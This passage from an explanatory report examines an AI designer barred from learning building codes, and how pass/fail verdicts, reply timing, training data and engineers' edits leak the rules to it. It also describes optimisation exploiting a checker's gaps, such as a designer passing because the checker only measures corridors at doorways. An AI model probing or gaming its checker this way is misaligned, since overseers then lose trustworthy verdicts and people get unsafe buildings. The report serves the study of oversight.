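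The simulated search cut the number of trials from 174 to 50. If the same ratio held for the office floor, which no experiment has shown, 103 submissions would become about 30, and the human reviews would take a little over a year. But the simulated search had two advantages over the office designer. Every stable material returned measurements of the relevant properties, and the classifier had to learn one kind of failure instead of 44.

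A second simulation in the same paper, a search for the most potent of 270 possible drug molecules, suggests that learning about failures is less useful when they are less common. The simulation used real laboratory results for 96 of the molecules and a model's predictions for the rest. Random search tried half the molecules before it found the best one. A method that almost ignored which syntheses were likely to fail needed to try only 7.6%, slightly less than any method that took this into account. Only about a quarter of random trials failed, compared with 90% for the solar materials. A designer whose layouts usually pass has much less reason to study the checker than one whose layouts nearly always fail.

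The most striking figures come from searches with richer feedback than yes or no. Maguire and colleagues looked for an alloy that met five requirements, including a high melting point and a low density. Only 22 of about 40,000 candidates qualified, so blind sampling would have taken well over a thousand trials. Their method found the first one after eight rounds on average over 200 simulated runs. However, it received a separate result for each requirement. Four of the five results were measured values, provided only if the alloy first passed a yes-or-no test of whether it could be processed. The study therefore shows how well a search can work with an informative checker, but offers little evidence about searches that receive only a yes or no.

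The same study found a way to speed up the search without disclosing any rules. When the method started with rough physical estimates, such as the average melting point of an alloy's ingredients, it had its first success after four rounds instead of eight. A restricted designer has technical knowledge of this kind. It understands how fire spreads, so without seeing any rules it can assume from the start that a layout is less likely to pass if a desk is far from every exit.

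### The stand-in model

The classifier in step 2 is a *stand-in model* of the checker, which learns from past verdicts to predict whether the checker will pass a design. The method needs fewer submissions because of this classifier. If verdicts help the designer do better than blind resampling, they must be changing which layouts it submits next. Choosing layouts this way amounts to predicting the checker's verdicts, even without a separate classifier.

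In the solar-material test, for example, one of the methods that Hickman and colleagues compared had no classifier. It recorded each failure as if the material had performed as badly as the worst one measured so far, and trained its ordinary model of merit on these invented scores. It found a suitable material after trying 4.2% of the candidates, almost as few as the best classifier. The model had learned from the verdicts to predict low scores for anything resembling a past failure. A firm that forbade its designer to build a classifier might therefore still get a model that does much the same job.

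A good stand-in model gives the designer a narrow form of the ability that the restriction rules out. A classifier trained on office floors contains no clauses or agency names, and it might be useless for a hospital. The fewer submissions the firm wants to pay for, the more the designer has to learn from each one, though how much can be learned about the rules from the verdicts is a separate calculation.

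It also matters whether a program or a person does the checking, because a stand-in for one human reviewer is a human model of the kind that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, while a stand-in for a program models only software.

The search also tends to make the stand-in most accurate near the limits of what the checker accepts. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (Tian, Zuniga and colleagues, 2024) examined nine engineering problems, including a pressure vessel, a welded beam and a gearbox. In all nine, the best permitted design lay on the boundary between passing and failing. The paper's method uses this by allowing trials with somewhat less than a 50% chance of passing, as predicted by the average of several neural networks trained on the verdicts. It gives more leeway where the networks disagree. Over runs of 200 trials, ten of them random, it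 generally matched or beat the other methods.

Tian and colleagues add that the best design may lie well inside the permitted region when people, rather than physics, set the limits. People set building codes too, but each extra inch of corridor leaves less floor space for desks. The best layouts will therefore probably have corridors of almost exactly 44 inches, and a designer searching for them will learn that figure fairly precisely.

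### Telling the designer more

An efficient search produces a model of the checker anyway, so the firm might do better to choose what it discloses. Suppose a layout's north corridor is 41 inches wide and the minimum is 44.

| Arrangement | What the designer receives | What it can learn from this |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Fail | Something in the layout breaks some rule |
| Failed element | Fail, because of the north corridor | Some rule applies to corridors |
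| Clause | Fail, because of the north corridor, with the clause number | Which failures share a rule, and where to find the text |
| Margin | Fail, because the north corridor is 3 inches too narrow | The limit is 44 inches |
| Number in advance | An instruction to make the corridor at least 44 inches wide | The limit, before any submission |
| Repair | A corrected layout, or nothing | The limit if it sees the correction, otherwise nothing |

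Naming the failed element reduced 103 submissions to 2.4 rounds, but that calculation assumed the designer could fix each part separately. In a building, the extra three inches must be taken from another space, and the room next door may then fall below its minimum area. Wu, Nousias and Borrmann (2025), in *Design Healing framework for automated code compliance*, warn that correcting one violation can cause another, in cycles that may never end. The true number of rounds would be higher than 2.4, though probably still far below 103.

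The checker could also answer questions about one rule at a time. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) describes methods that choose both a design and which constraint to test it against. They keep a separate model for each constraint and multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that a design passes them all. This would suit a firm whose fire and access specialists charge separately, since the designer could consult only the one whose answer it needed. But the designer would end up with a model of each rule, which is more detailed than a single model of the whole code.

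Citing the clause adds little for a designer that has never seen the code. The clause number lets it group its failures, so it can tell whether six failures broke the same rule or six different ones. An arbitrary label such as "rule 17" would do this equally well, and there seems to be no good reason to use the real number instead. The real number refers to a public document, so if any of that document's text got through the training data filters, or later appears in a prompt, the designer could use the number to connect the text to the verdicts.

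Reporting the margin, however, reveals the limit. If the designer draws 41 inches and the checker reports a shortfall of 3, the designer can calculate that the minimum is 44. For a rule that involves a measurement and that the designer meets only 1% of the time, it would need two submissions instead of 100. Margins also let the designer rank its failed layouts and work from the one closest to passing.

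Experiments suggest that margins help but don't make hard searches easy. When Perrone and colleagues replaced pass/fail answers with measured values on their ten problems, each with a single constraint, the share of failed trials fell from 53% to 45% for one version of their method but stayed at about 40% for a standard method. In *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization*, Ascia, Raponi and colleagues (2025) tried much harder problems, with up to 40 adjustable quantities and a margin for every constraint. They allowed 1,200 trials per run on problems with 40 quantities. With 39 constraints, their method found permitted designs on nearly all the test problems, while the older method it builds on consistently failed to. With 69 constraints or more, neither method converged effectively.

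The office floor has 44 rules and could easily have more than 40 adjustable dimensions if every wall and door is counted, which is near the limit of what that method handled. A floor plan may well be easier than the test functions, which are artificial and in some cases deliberately difficult. But 1,200 trials would take a human reviewer 46 years at ten working days each, and in those tests the method received far more information than a yes-or-no answer.

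### Giving the numbers in advance

If the checker's answers will reveal the 44 inches anyway, the firm could put the figure in the brief, without saying that it comes from a regulation, and avoid the submissions needed to find it. In Hickman and colleagues' terms, this turns a hidden constraint into a known one, which the designer can meet from its first drawing.

The firm can get most of the benefit without translating every rule. Suppose it supplies numbers for 40 of the 44 rules and the designer always obeys them. The other four, perhaps those that depend on an official's judgement, stay with the checker. If a layout has a 90% chance of meeting each of these, it meets all four with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66%, so the designer needs 1.5 submissions on average, or about three weeks of human review. If ten rules stay with the checker, the average rises to 2.9 submissions, or about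 six weeks.

Exceptions are harder to translate. For example, the code allows 36-inch corridors where they serve fewer than 50 people, but nobody knows how many people a corridor will serve until the designer has drawn the layout. The person writing the brief can include the exception as a condition on the number of occupants, which reveals more of the code's structure, or require 44 inches everywhere and lose some floor space.

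Giving the designer forty numbers from the building code still breaks a strict reading of the restriction, but it looks safer than giving it a long series of verdicts. A stand-in model learned from verdicts reproduces what the checker actually does, including any corridors the checker measures wrongly. A designer given only the number 44 has the rule as written and can't learn about those mistakes from it.

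For rules about plain dimensions, giving the designer the numbers in advance seems to take less effort and disclose less than giving yes-or-no answers on each design. It doesn't help with rules that depend on a reviewer's judgement, where verdicts would also reveal the most about the reviewer.

### Letting another system make the repairs

The remaining possibility is to have a separate system make the corrections. The designer produces a layout that is good on technical grounds, and a system with access to the building code adjusts it until it complies. Commercial checkers already do a little of this. Solibri can suggest simple changes in text, such as a higher fire rating for a wall, but the architect has to make them.

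Design Healing, the framework that Wu and colleagues built, goes further. It treats the checker as a black box and uses its results as the starting point for changes to the building model. The rules in their study came from the International Building Code and concerned space, such as minimum corridor widths and room areas. The model must be parametric, so that changing one dimension moves the parts that depend on it. The repair then proceeds in stages:

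1. The framework represents the building as a graph, a network in which linked parts are those that affect each other. Starting from the part that broke the rule, it follows the links to find the dimensions that might need to change. It stays close to the violation at first and leaves the connections between rooms alone, and it widens the search only if it finds no solution there.
2. A sensitivity analysis varies these dimensions to find out which ones most affect the result of the check. The framework concentrates on those, because a search over a few dimensions takes far fewer samples than a search over all of them.
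3. It generates alternative layouts by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads a limited number of samples evenly over the range of each dimension. Prior knowledge directs the samples towards values that are likely to comply. If a corridor is too narrow, for instance, there is no point in trying narrower ones.
4. It measures how far each compliant alternative departs from the original. The measure is a weighted distance, which combines the changes in all the dimensions and allows some to count for more than others. The architect can then choose an alternative close to the first design.

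In the office example, the framework might find that moving one partition by three inches widens the north corridor enough, and rank that change above moving a staircase. Wu and colleagues tested the framework on several scenarios and report that it resolved the spatial violations in them. They present the framework as a proof of concept. It covers only rules that software can already translate and check. An architect sets the limits on what may change and picks the final version.

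This arrangement suits a restricted designer because the repairs can happen after its work is over. The designer submits one layout and never learns whether it passed, so the repairer and the checker can go through any number of rounds without teaching it the regulations. That holds only if the designer never sees the corrected layout. If the layout comes back for further work, the designer can compare the two versions, find that a corridor has grown from 41 inches to 44, and learn as much as if it had been told the margin by which the corridor failed.

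Keeping the layout away from the designer is risky because a repair can damage the technical work. The partition that moved three inches may have carried a duct or braced a ceiling, and the system that moved it may not be able to account for air flow or loads. The firm then has to test the repaired layout for technical faults without consulting the designer, which it can do with ordinary engineering software when the changes are small. Larger repairs need a repairer that is also a capable designer. If that repairer is an advanced AI system, the firm has built one that understands both engineering and the code, which is the combination it set out to avoid. Design Healing, by contrast, is a fixed search procedure for adjusting dimensions. It can be this limited because the layouts it receives are already close to compliance.

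## What the verdicts teach the designer about the rules

A designer that sees many verdicts can learn the regulations from them, so the restriction fails in its strict form. A few hundred well-chosen submissions are enough to work out the limits in 44 simple rules, and the designer can then predict what the checker will accept. The restriction was meant to keep human models out of the designer, but whether it does so is a separate question that depends mostly on who does the checking.

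### How much a verdict can carry

Information theory limits what a yes-or-no answer can convey. Suppose that, before it hears back, the designer gives its layout a probability *p* of passing. On average, the verdict then carries at most

H(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a question whose two answers were equally likely. H(*p*) peaks at 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and falls to about 0.08 when *p* is 0.01. These are averages over the two possible answers. At *p* = 0.01, a "fail" carries only 0.014 bits, because the designer expected it, while a "pass" carries 6.6.

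In blind resampling, where the designer draws every layout afresh, the verdicts up to the first pass carry at most H(*p*)/*p* bits in total on average. The three cases below were used earlier to estimate how long such a search takes.

| Chance of meeting each rule | Chance of passing | Average submissions | Bits per verdict | Bits in the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.5% | 9.6 | 0.48 | 4.6 |
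| 90% | 0.97% | 103 | 0.079 | 8.1 |
| 80% | 0.005% | about 18,400 | 0.00085 | 15.6 |

The number of verdicts is therefore not a reliable measure of how much information has leaked. In the last row, the designer receives nearly 180 times as many verdicts as in the row above but learns at most about twice as much. Most of the information comes from the final pass, which shows that a particular layout satisfies all 44 rules.

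A designer can learn far more about the rules by choosing informative submissions. If each submission has an even chance of passing, 103 verdicts can carry up to 103 bits instead of eight.

### Finding the limits

Suppose the designer knows only that the minimum corridor width is between 600 and 2,000 mm. That leaves about 1,400 possible values, and since log<sub>2</sub> 1,400 is 10.5, no method is guaranteed to find the right one in fewer than 11 verdicts. Halving the range each time takes exactly 11. If the true minimum is 1,118 mm (44 inches), the designer submits 1,300 mm (pass), 950 (fail), 1,125 (pass), 1,037, 1,081, 1,103 and 1,114 (all fail), 1,119 (pass), 1,116 and 1,117 (both fail), and finally 1,118 (pass).

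The search must start from a layout that passes. If the designer then changes only the corridor, a "fail" must be due to the corridor. Without that starting point, any of the other 43 rules could be responsible.

Repeating the search for 44 limits takes 44 × 11 = 484 verdicts. A program that checks a layout in 4.4 minutes can deliver them in a day and a half, while a human reviewer who takes ten working days per layout would need more than 18 years. The limits amount to about 460 bits, the size of 58 characters of plain text.

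Real rules interact, which makes their limits harder to find. But no architect needs to know a limit to the millimetre, and finding it to the nearest inch takes six verdicts per rule, or 264 for all 44 rules.

Computer scientists call this kind of question a *membership query*. Dana Angluin, whose 1987 and 1988 papers laid much of the groundwork for the theory, studied a learner that tries to identify a hidden set by asking whether one item after another belongs to it. Here the set is all the layouts that the checker passes. The number of questions depends on the shape of the set. A threshold takes few questions to find because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. But suppose a design has 20 yes-or-no features and only one combination of them passes. Each "no" rules out a single combination, as in guessing a password, so the learner may need 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 questions,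 more than a million. Building codes are much closer to the threshold case, since most of their rules set a minimum or a maximum.

Angluin also considered *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a complete description of the set and, if the description is wrong, receives an item it misclassifies. Some sets that take impractically many membership queries to learn become learnable when the learner can also ask equivalence queries. The checker doesn't answer equivalence queries, but a designer gets similar information whenever its stand-in model confidently predicts that a layout will pass and the layout fails.

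The classifier in Bayesian optimisation is a learner of this sort, but it is used to steer the search towards good designs, and what it learns about the constraints is a by-product. It never tries to state the rule. *srMO-BO-3GP* (Tran, Eldred and colleagues, 2020) used one to design the package that holds a computer chip, among other test problems. The method also assumes that a design's feasibility label never changes, which is reasonable for a simulation that fails in the same way every time but less reasonable for a plan reviewer.

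### Limits, categories, purposes and habits

There is more to regulatory knowledge than limits, and verdicts convey some parts of it much more readily than others.

Categories take longer to learn than numbers. The designer can discover the exception for lightly used corridors only by submitting a narrow corridor that serves few people and seeing it pass. The cut-off is then one more threshold, which the designer can find with eight verdicts if it lies between 10 and 200 people. But a designer that works only on offices will never learn that school corridors may have to be 72 inches wide, because none of its submissions tests that rule.

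A rule's purpose is the hardest thing to infer from verdicts. A 44-inch minimum corridor width could be meant to let two lines of people walk side by side or to leave room for moving furniture, and the same corridors would pass and fail either way. A designer that understands crowds and smoke might guess the right purpose, particularly once it noticed that busier corridors have to be wider, but it would be relying on its technical knowledge, with the verdicts as a hint. Verdicts are therefore a bad way to get a designer that understands the purposes of rules, even though the firm would gain most from such a designer, since sound designs depend on those purposes.

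The designer can learn a reviewer's habits from verdicts that depart from the code. Suppose a reviewer passes 43-inch corridors when the drawings are tidy and rejects them when the drawings are cluttered. The code treats both layouts the same, so the difference in verdicts comes from the reviewer.

A good stand-in model would learn whichever of these things best predicted the next verdict, so what it learned would depend on the checker. For a rule engine, it would learn the limits and categories as the programmers coded them, including any mistakes. If the engine skips any slab whose thickness has a label it doesn't recognize, the stand-in will learn that such slabs always pass. People would affect the stand-in only indirectly, through how the programmers interpreted the regulations.

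A language-model checker falls somewhere in between. A stand-in trained on GPT-5's verdicts in the Florida roof test would learn GPT-5's leniency about sheathing. It might also learn which phrases in a design's description lead the checker to the wrong passage of the code. These are a program's tendencies, but the program learned from human writing, so it may share others with people, such as giving weight to a confident explanation. How well a stand-in for such a checker would predict real reviewers' verdicts is an open question.

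If the checker is a human reviewer, the stand-in would contain that person's reading of the vague clauses, their strictness and the things they tend to overlook. This information is the closest to what the restriction was meant to exclude, but it also leaks by far the most slowly. At ten working days per verdict, a reviewer returns about 26 verdicts a year, which carry at most 26 bits, while a program that takes 4.4 minutes per layout could return more than 300 a day. The slow pace gives no protection if someone trains the designer on a building department's archive, which already holds thousands of decisions.

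### Reply times and inconsistent rulings

The limit of one bit per verdict holds only if the designer sees nothing else. Suppose a program applies the 44 rules in a fixed order, spends six seconds on each and stops at the first violation. A "fail" after one minute then means that the layout broke the tenth rule. The verdict and its timing together distinguish 45 outcomes instead of two, so a reply can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 45, or about 5.5 bits. The firm would be revealing which rule failed without realizing it, which could spare the designer most of the submissions it would otherwise need.

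A human reviewer's timing is less precise, but it also reveals something about the reviewer. A rejection on the first morning suggests an obvious fault. A pass after three weeks suggests that the reviewer hesitated, from which the designer can infer that the layout is close to a limit and learn what this reviewer finds difficult.

Inconsistent rulings make the rules harder to learn, but they can also reveal something about the reviewers. If a reviewer gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, each verdict carries at most 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits, about the rule, and finding the corridor width takes around 20 verdicts at best instead of 11. But real inconsistency is seldom random. If the wrong answers come mostly on Friday afternoons, or from one of two colleagues who share the work, the missing 0.47 bits are information about the reviewers. A designer could even submit the same layout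 twice to find out how firm a person's first verdict was, though a second verdict from a rule engine would add no information.

### Routes that bypass the checker

The designer may learn the rules without any verdicts, most obviously from its training data. An AI system that designs offices has probably studied plans of real offices, whose architects had to satisfy a code. Developers dislike giving floor space to corridors, so a large collection of American plans will contain many corridors of exactly 44 inches and few slightly narrower ones. That cluster reveals the limit about as clearly as a binary search would. Plans from many jurisdictions and decades would blur it into several clusters, but the designer could still infer that somebody sets limits.

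*Thoughts on Human Models* mentions research that recovers human preferences from the state of the world in much this way. As a partial remedy, it suggests training a system in environments generated by a program instead of on text and video made by people. For the office floor, the designer would train on invented buildings, and the firm would have to take care that whoever wrote the generator did not include the building code in it.

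The designer can also learn about the rules from the wording of the task. The firm's brief asks for two staircases. The geometry of one office floor doesn't require exactly two, and the second is probably there because codes commonly require a second way out. A person who knows the regulations will find it hard to write a brief that reveals nothing about them.

The engineers who maintain the designer can also pass it information about the rules. If 99 layouts in 100 fail, they will look for the reason, and they can read the regulations. An engineer who raises the default corridor width from 36 inches to 48 gives the designer, in one edit, information it would otherwise need several verdicts to learn. Engineers can pass on information even if they never change a dimension. If they build 16 versions of the designer and keep the one that passes most often, their choice carries up to four bits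 of information about the checker, because log<sub>2</sub> 16 is 4. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls this outer-loop optimisation, and limiting the designer's submissions does not slow it.

### Whether withheld knowledge stays out

These routes matter less if a designer that starts out ignorant tends to stay ignorant. The filtering experiments described earlier gave some reason to expect this. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as a readiness to produce toxic text. If they are right, filtering will work best on clause numbers and corridor widths, which are fairly harmless. The most important knowledge to remove is a general sense of how people judge and what they overlook, but this is spread across almost everything people write.

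They also argue that the main obstacle to an attacker retraining a filtered model would be the lack of good data. The set of biology documents and test questions they used cost its makers more than $200,000 to build. A restricted designer does not face the same shortage, because an automated checker will label as many layouts as the designer submits.

Filtering out whole documents also misses small fragments unless the filter removes a great deal of harmless text too. Rathi and Radford recall that the language model GPT-2, trained on English documents, picked up basic French from scattered quotations. In their experiments, filtering whole documents set the largest models back by the equivalent of a 30-fold cut in training compute, far less than filtering individual tokens did. Mentions of building rules are similarly scattered through engineering texts, so a document filter would probably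 leave many of them in.

A model can also piece together what a filter removed. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained deliberate errors. The model could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, although no training document had named it. In another test, models were trained only on the results of single coin flips and could then state whether a coin was biased. Like a verdict, a coin flip has two possible outcomes and reveals very little by itself.

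The ability was unreliable in 2024, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. It also required a lot of data, about 5,000 distances for each hidden city. GPT-3.5 learned much less when the same facts were placed in its prompt, up to 200 at a time and with no room to reason step by step, than when it was trained on them. Current models are far stronger and normally reason before they answer, so that last comparison is weak evidence of how a designer built today would handle a list of the verdicts on its designs.

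The Paris result suggests that counting bits can understate a leak. The distances identified a city the model already knew about, including facts about French food that the distances did not contain. Corridor widths could do the same. A minimum of 1,118 mm, which looks arbitrary in millimetres, is 44 inches, and the other limits in the Massachusetts rule are 24, 36 and 72 inches. A designer that has found three or four such values may infer that they are human conventions from a country that builds in inches. It could then draw on whatever the filter missed about American building practice.

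Later experiments had similar results. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that one group trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and the model began to behave in general as if it were living in that century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose between two options according to a hidden pattern, such as always taking the risky one, and could in some cases then describe the pattern in words. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models learn more from sources that their later training data confirm. Verdicts might likewise confirm a stray paragraph about exit widths in the designer's training data, so that the designer learns more from it.

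The most detailed evidence comes from chess, where breaking a rule makes a move illegal, much as it makes a corridor illegal. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with the attack, which rules out most ordinary moves. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained some models only on games without any checks, then showed them the first check in unfamiliar games. In 65–68% of games, the legal reply these models ranked first was the move the human player had made, compared with 68–71% for models trained normally.

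A harder test used pairs of positions and the same two quiet moves, with only one move legal in the first position and only the other legal in the second. Models trained without any examples of check preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs at the smallest model size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93–97% for normally trained models. This suggests that the models trained without checks had learned a good part of the rule from the rest of their chess training.

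The models still had not learned that a player must get out of check. In a related experiment, the replies to check stayed in the text, but the models were not trained to predict them. One such model gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been fine if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for a normal model. The analogy with the office is fairly close. A designer that understands fire may already prefer layouts with good escape routes without knowing that some of the others are forbidden.

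When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training, the most advanced version of each model learned to respond to check with less than 1% of the data needed to learn it from scratch, or 3–7.5% counting some warm-up steps that contained none of the restored material. As a control, they taught the same models a scrambled rule, in which every correct reply stood for some other, fixed move. The two rules were equally hard to learn from scratch, but these models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled one. By analogy, a designer should quickly recover the parts of a building code that follow from physics and be slower with those that rest on convention, such as the width of a soldier's shoulders in 1914.

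The same work explains how filtering can look stronger by one measure and weaker by another as models grow. Marosi and Antal compare the odds of a legal reply, meaning its probability divided by that of a reply that leaves the king in danger. Early in training, a model without the relevant examples had about 13% of the odds of a normal model. Later it had only 1.4%, because the normal model had improved more, yet the later version needed much less data to catch up. A model's score on the withheld skill told the researchers almost nothing about how fast it would learn. Among models scoring near the bottom, the score correctly predicted which of two would learn faster 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A firm would be relying on this kind of score if it concluded that its restriction was secure because tests showed that its designer knew nothing about regulations.

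The effect also appeared outside chess. Marosi and Antal filtered 97% of the material on Rust, a programming language, out of the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they restored the material, the model closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the data that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. They also point out that the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood were 0.055% of those models' training data, whereas the Rust model's further training on the full text amounted to as much as 13% of its original total. O'Brien and colleagues' models may have resisted partly because the attack was small.

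These models learned from the withheld material itself, with the right answer in every example. A few hundred pass-or-fail verdicts carry far less information. What the models learned was also sometimes narrow, so a designer that has learned the rules for corridors may know no more about the rules for stairs. When Marosi and Antal trained a model on about 3,000 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block, it improved greatly on other knight checks but not at all on positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

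There are ways to make a model's ignorance last longer. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on filtered text and periodically interrupted the training to push it towards worse predictions on medical text. Matching an unfiltered model's grasp of medical articles then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. According to *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a model can lose a rare rule even without such pressure if the mix of training text changes, even when every example of the rule stays in. However, that experiment used a model with only 11.5 million parameters and a single rule about pronouns.

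A different technique confines the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so developers can remove that part later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that one training run then yields two models, one with the knowledge and one without. A firm could use the first as its checker and the second as its designer. However, the two would probably share many misunderstandings about buildings, which is a serious drawback in a checker.

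### Feedback on results and feedback on process

Keeping human information away from the designer has a drawback even when it works. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in 2021 about whether the drawback is worth accepting.

By then, Garrabrant wanted to avoid human models mainly because a system's thoughts are hard to inspect. If a system isn't supposed to think about people at all, its overseers only have to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He could imagine that becoming possible after perhaps 20 years of serious effort. If the system is allowed to think about people for good reasons, its overseers have to distinguish those thoughts from attempts at manipulation, and he saw no hope of that.

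His argument affects the choice of checker. A designer that learns from a human reviewer's verdicts will normally think about that reviewer as part of its work, so finding such thoughts would no longer show that something was wrong. With a rule engine, the overseers could keep the simpler test of treating any such thoughts as a sign of a problem.

Shah first held that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task and only slightly on the source of the feedback. A system trained to do physics will learn little about people even if people grade it, and one trained to sell things will learn a lot about them whoever grades it. Later in the conversation, he accepted that feedback on process, which judges how the system reached its answer, carries much more information about the people who give it than feedback on results does. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people,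 because whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on who is watching. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a figure he admitted making up, and add perhaps 1% in a sales system.

A pass/fail verdict on a layout is close to the least informative feedback on results that a designer could get, so the arrangement does well by this standard. But Shah's original point still applies. When the checker is a person, the result is that person's opinion, and satisfying them is a task about people even though the designer draws only layouts.

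One listener thought that shared information was too crude a measure, since anything that understands physics shares some information with people who understand it. He proposed counting only what physics does not already explain. Garrabrant agreed that the right concept had not been invented yet. Under the listener's proposal, the beam depth required by a building code would hardly count as human information, while the 44 inches would count almost in full.

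Without feedback on process, people lose oversight of how the designer reasons. Garrabrant granted that a system trained only on results has to find its own way of reasoning, through something like evolution, and may end up with one that people can't follow. In the office example, one designer might pass because it models smoke correctly, and another because it has learned that the checker measures corridors only at the doorways. The verdict is the same for both. Someone who looked at their reasoning could tell them apart and correct the second, but the correction would teach that designer what its overseers look for.

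Garrabrant and Shah both accepted that these risks differ in kind and are hard to weigh against each other. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every available plan and wanted more work on systems without human models because so few people were doing any. Shah, however, thought that relying on human oversight was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, and he would not have put resources into the alternative.

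Shah thought a system confined to science and engineering would be the safer choice while it was only somewhat more capable than people. Far beyond that level, it frightened him more, because it could learn about people very quickly once it had a reason to. Marosi and Antal's results, five years later, give his worry some support, since the models that had made the most general progress needed the least data to pick up what their developers had withheld.

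## How optimisation finds the checker's gaps

A designer can get unsound layouts past the checker without knowing anything about the rules. If nearly all of its layouts are unsound and the checker misses a few, those few can outnumber the sound layouts that pass. Any process that then selects from the passing layouts or learns from them may favour the unsound ones.

### How many passing designs are sound

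Let *q* be the share of the designer's candidates that are sound, *s* the share of sound candidates that pass, and *f* the share of unsound candidates that pass. A random candidate is sound and passes with probability *qs*. It is unsound and passes with probability (1 − *q*)*f*. Dividing the sound passes by all the passes gives the chance that a passing design is sound:

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

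Suppose the designer of the office floor produces 10,000 layouts, and 1% of them are sound. The checker passes 95% of the sound layouts and 2% of the unsound ones.

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound layouts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unsound layouts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 passing layouts (32%) are sound, even though the checker judges 98% of all the layouts correctly. Unsound layouts outnumber sound ones 99 to 1, so even a 2% error rate produces more false passes than there are sound layouts.

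A checker that never rejected a sound layout would raise the figure only to 34%. Halving *f* to 1% would raise it to 49%. To make 90% of the passing layouts sound, the firm would have to either cut *f* to about 0.1% or keep the same checker and find a designer that gets 16% of its layouts right instead of 1%.

The firm will have trouble measuring *f* because it also includes unsound designs that the code allows, such as the floor with two staircases side by side. Comparing the checker's verdicts with experts' reading of the code won't reveal these designs, so the firm needs other evidence, such as that from a sealed checker, whose verdicts never reach the designer.

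*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for language models that generate many answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. It calls the result a *precision ceiling*, because extra attempts cannot raise it. Suppose the designer generates each layout independently and stops at the first pass or after *N* submissions. Its chance of ending with a sound layout is then the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *r* is the share of all candidates that pass, here 2.93%. After up to 100 submissions, the firm has a sound layout with probability 31%, an unsound one with probability 64%, and nothing with probability 5%. Removing the limit on submissions raises the chance of a sound layout only to 32%.

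### Choosing the cheapest pass

These figures assume that the firm picks a passing layout at random, but it would more likely pick the cheapest of the 293. Fire doors, smoke barriers and a second staircase well away from the first all cost money, so unsound layouts tend to be cheaper. If each of the 198 false passes costs less than each of the 95 sound layouts, the cheapest layout is unsound.

The costs of sound and unsound layouts would overlap in practice, since a sound layout may save money elsewhere. Suppose the costs in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the unsound layouts are cheaper on average by half a standard deviation. The cheapest of the 293 is then sound about 10% of the time. If the difference is a full standard deviation, the figure falls to about 2%, hardly better than the 1% for a layout that nobody has checked. The cheapest layout comes from the low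 end of the curves, where even a modest difference in average cost means that very few layouts are sound. Producing more candidates makes this worse, because the cheapest one then tends to lie even further out.

Ranking by cost causes the trouble, and another ranking might help. Iyengar shows that when a system submits its highest-scoring candidate, what matters is the soundness of the candidates at the top of the ranking, which can be higher or lower than the average for all accepted candidates. He compared selection methods on published answers from a language model, using a score called Weaver that combines the judgements of many imperfect graders. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the highest-scoring answer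 was right only about 43% of the time, against 46–49% when answers were accepted on a single judge's opinion.

For the office, ranking the passing layouts by simulated evacuation time would probably favour sound ones. Ranking them by number of desks is worse because corridors and staircases take up floor space that could hold desks.

Research on language models has found a related weakness in choosing the best-scoring of many answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes an earlier analysis in which the average quality of the chosen answer could stop improving as the number of samples grew if the model covered the good answers poorly. A method based on rejecting samples eased the problem.

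### Rejecting failures or learning from them

MacDermott argued that rejecting candidates that fail a test is fundamentally different from training against the test. His two results, 50% sound after rejection and 10% after training, both follow from the soundness formula. Under rejection, *q* is 10%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 10%. Training against a test that is easy to get round raises both *s* and *f* to 100%, so the formula reduces to *q*, which is 10%.

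He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. The first person who manages it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, so the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT and collects the money. Alice and Bob use the same test, but Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

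Plain resampling resembles Alice's method, and the layouts that pass are a fair sample of all the passing layouts the designer could produce. MacDermott's 50% depends on this fair sampling, which holds only if the firm keeps the first layout that passes and earlier verdicts don't influence later layouts.

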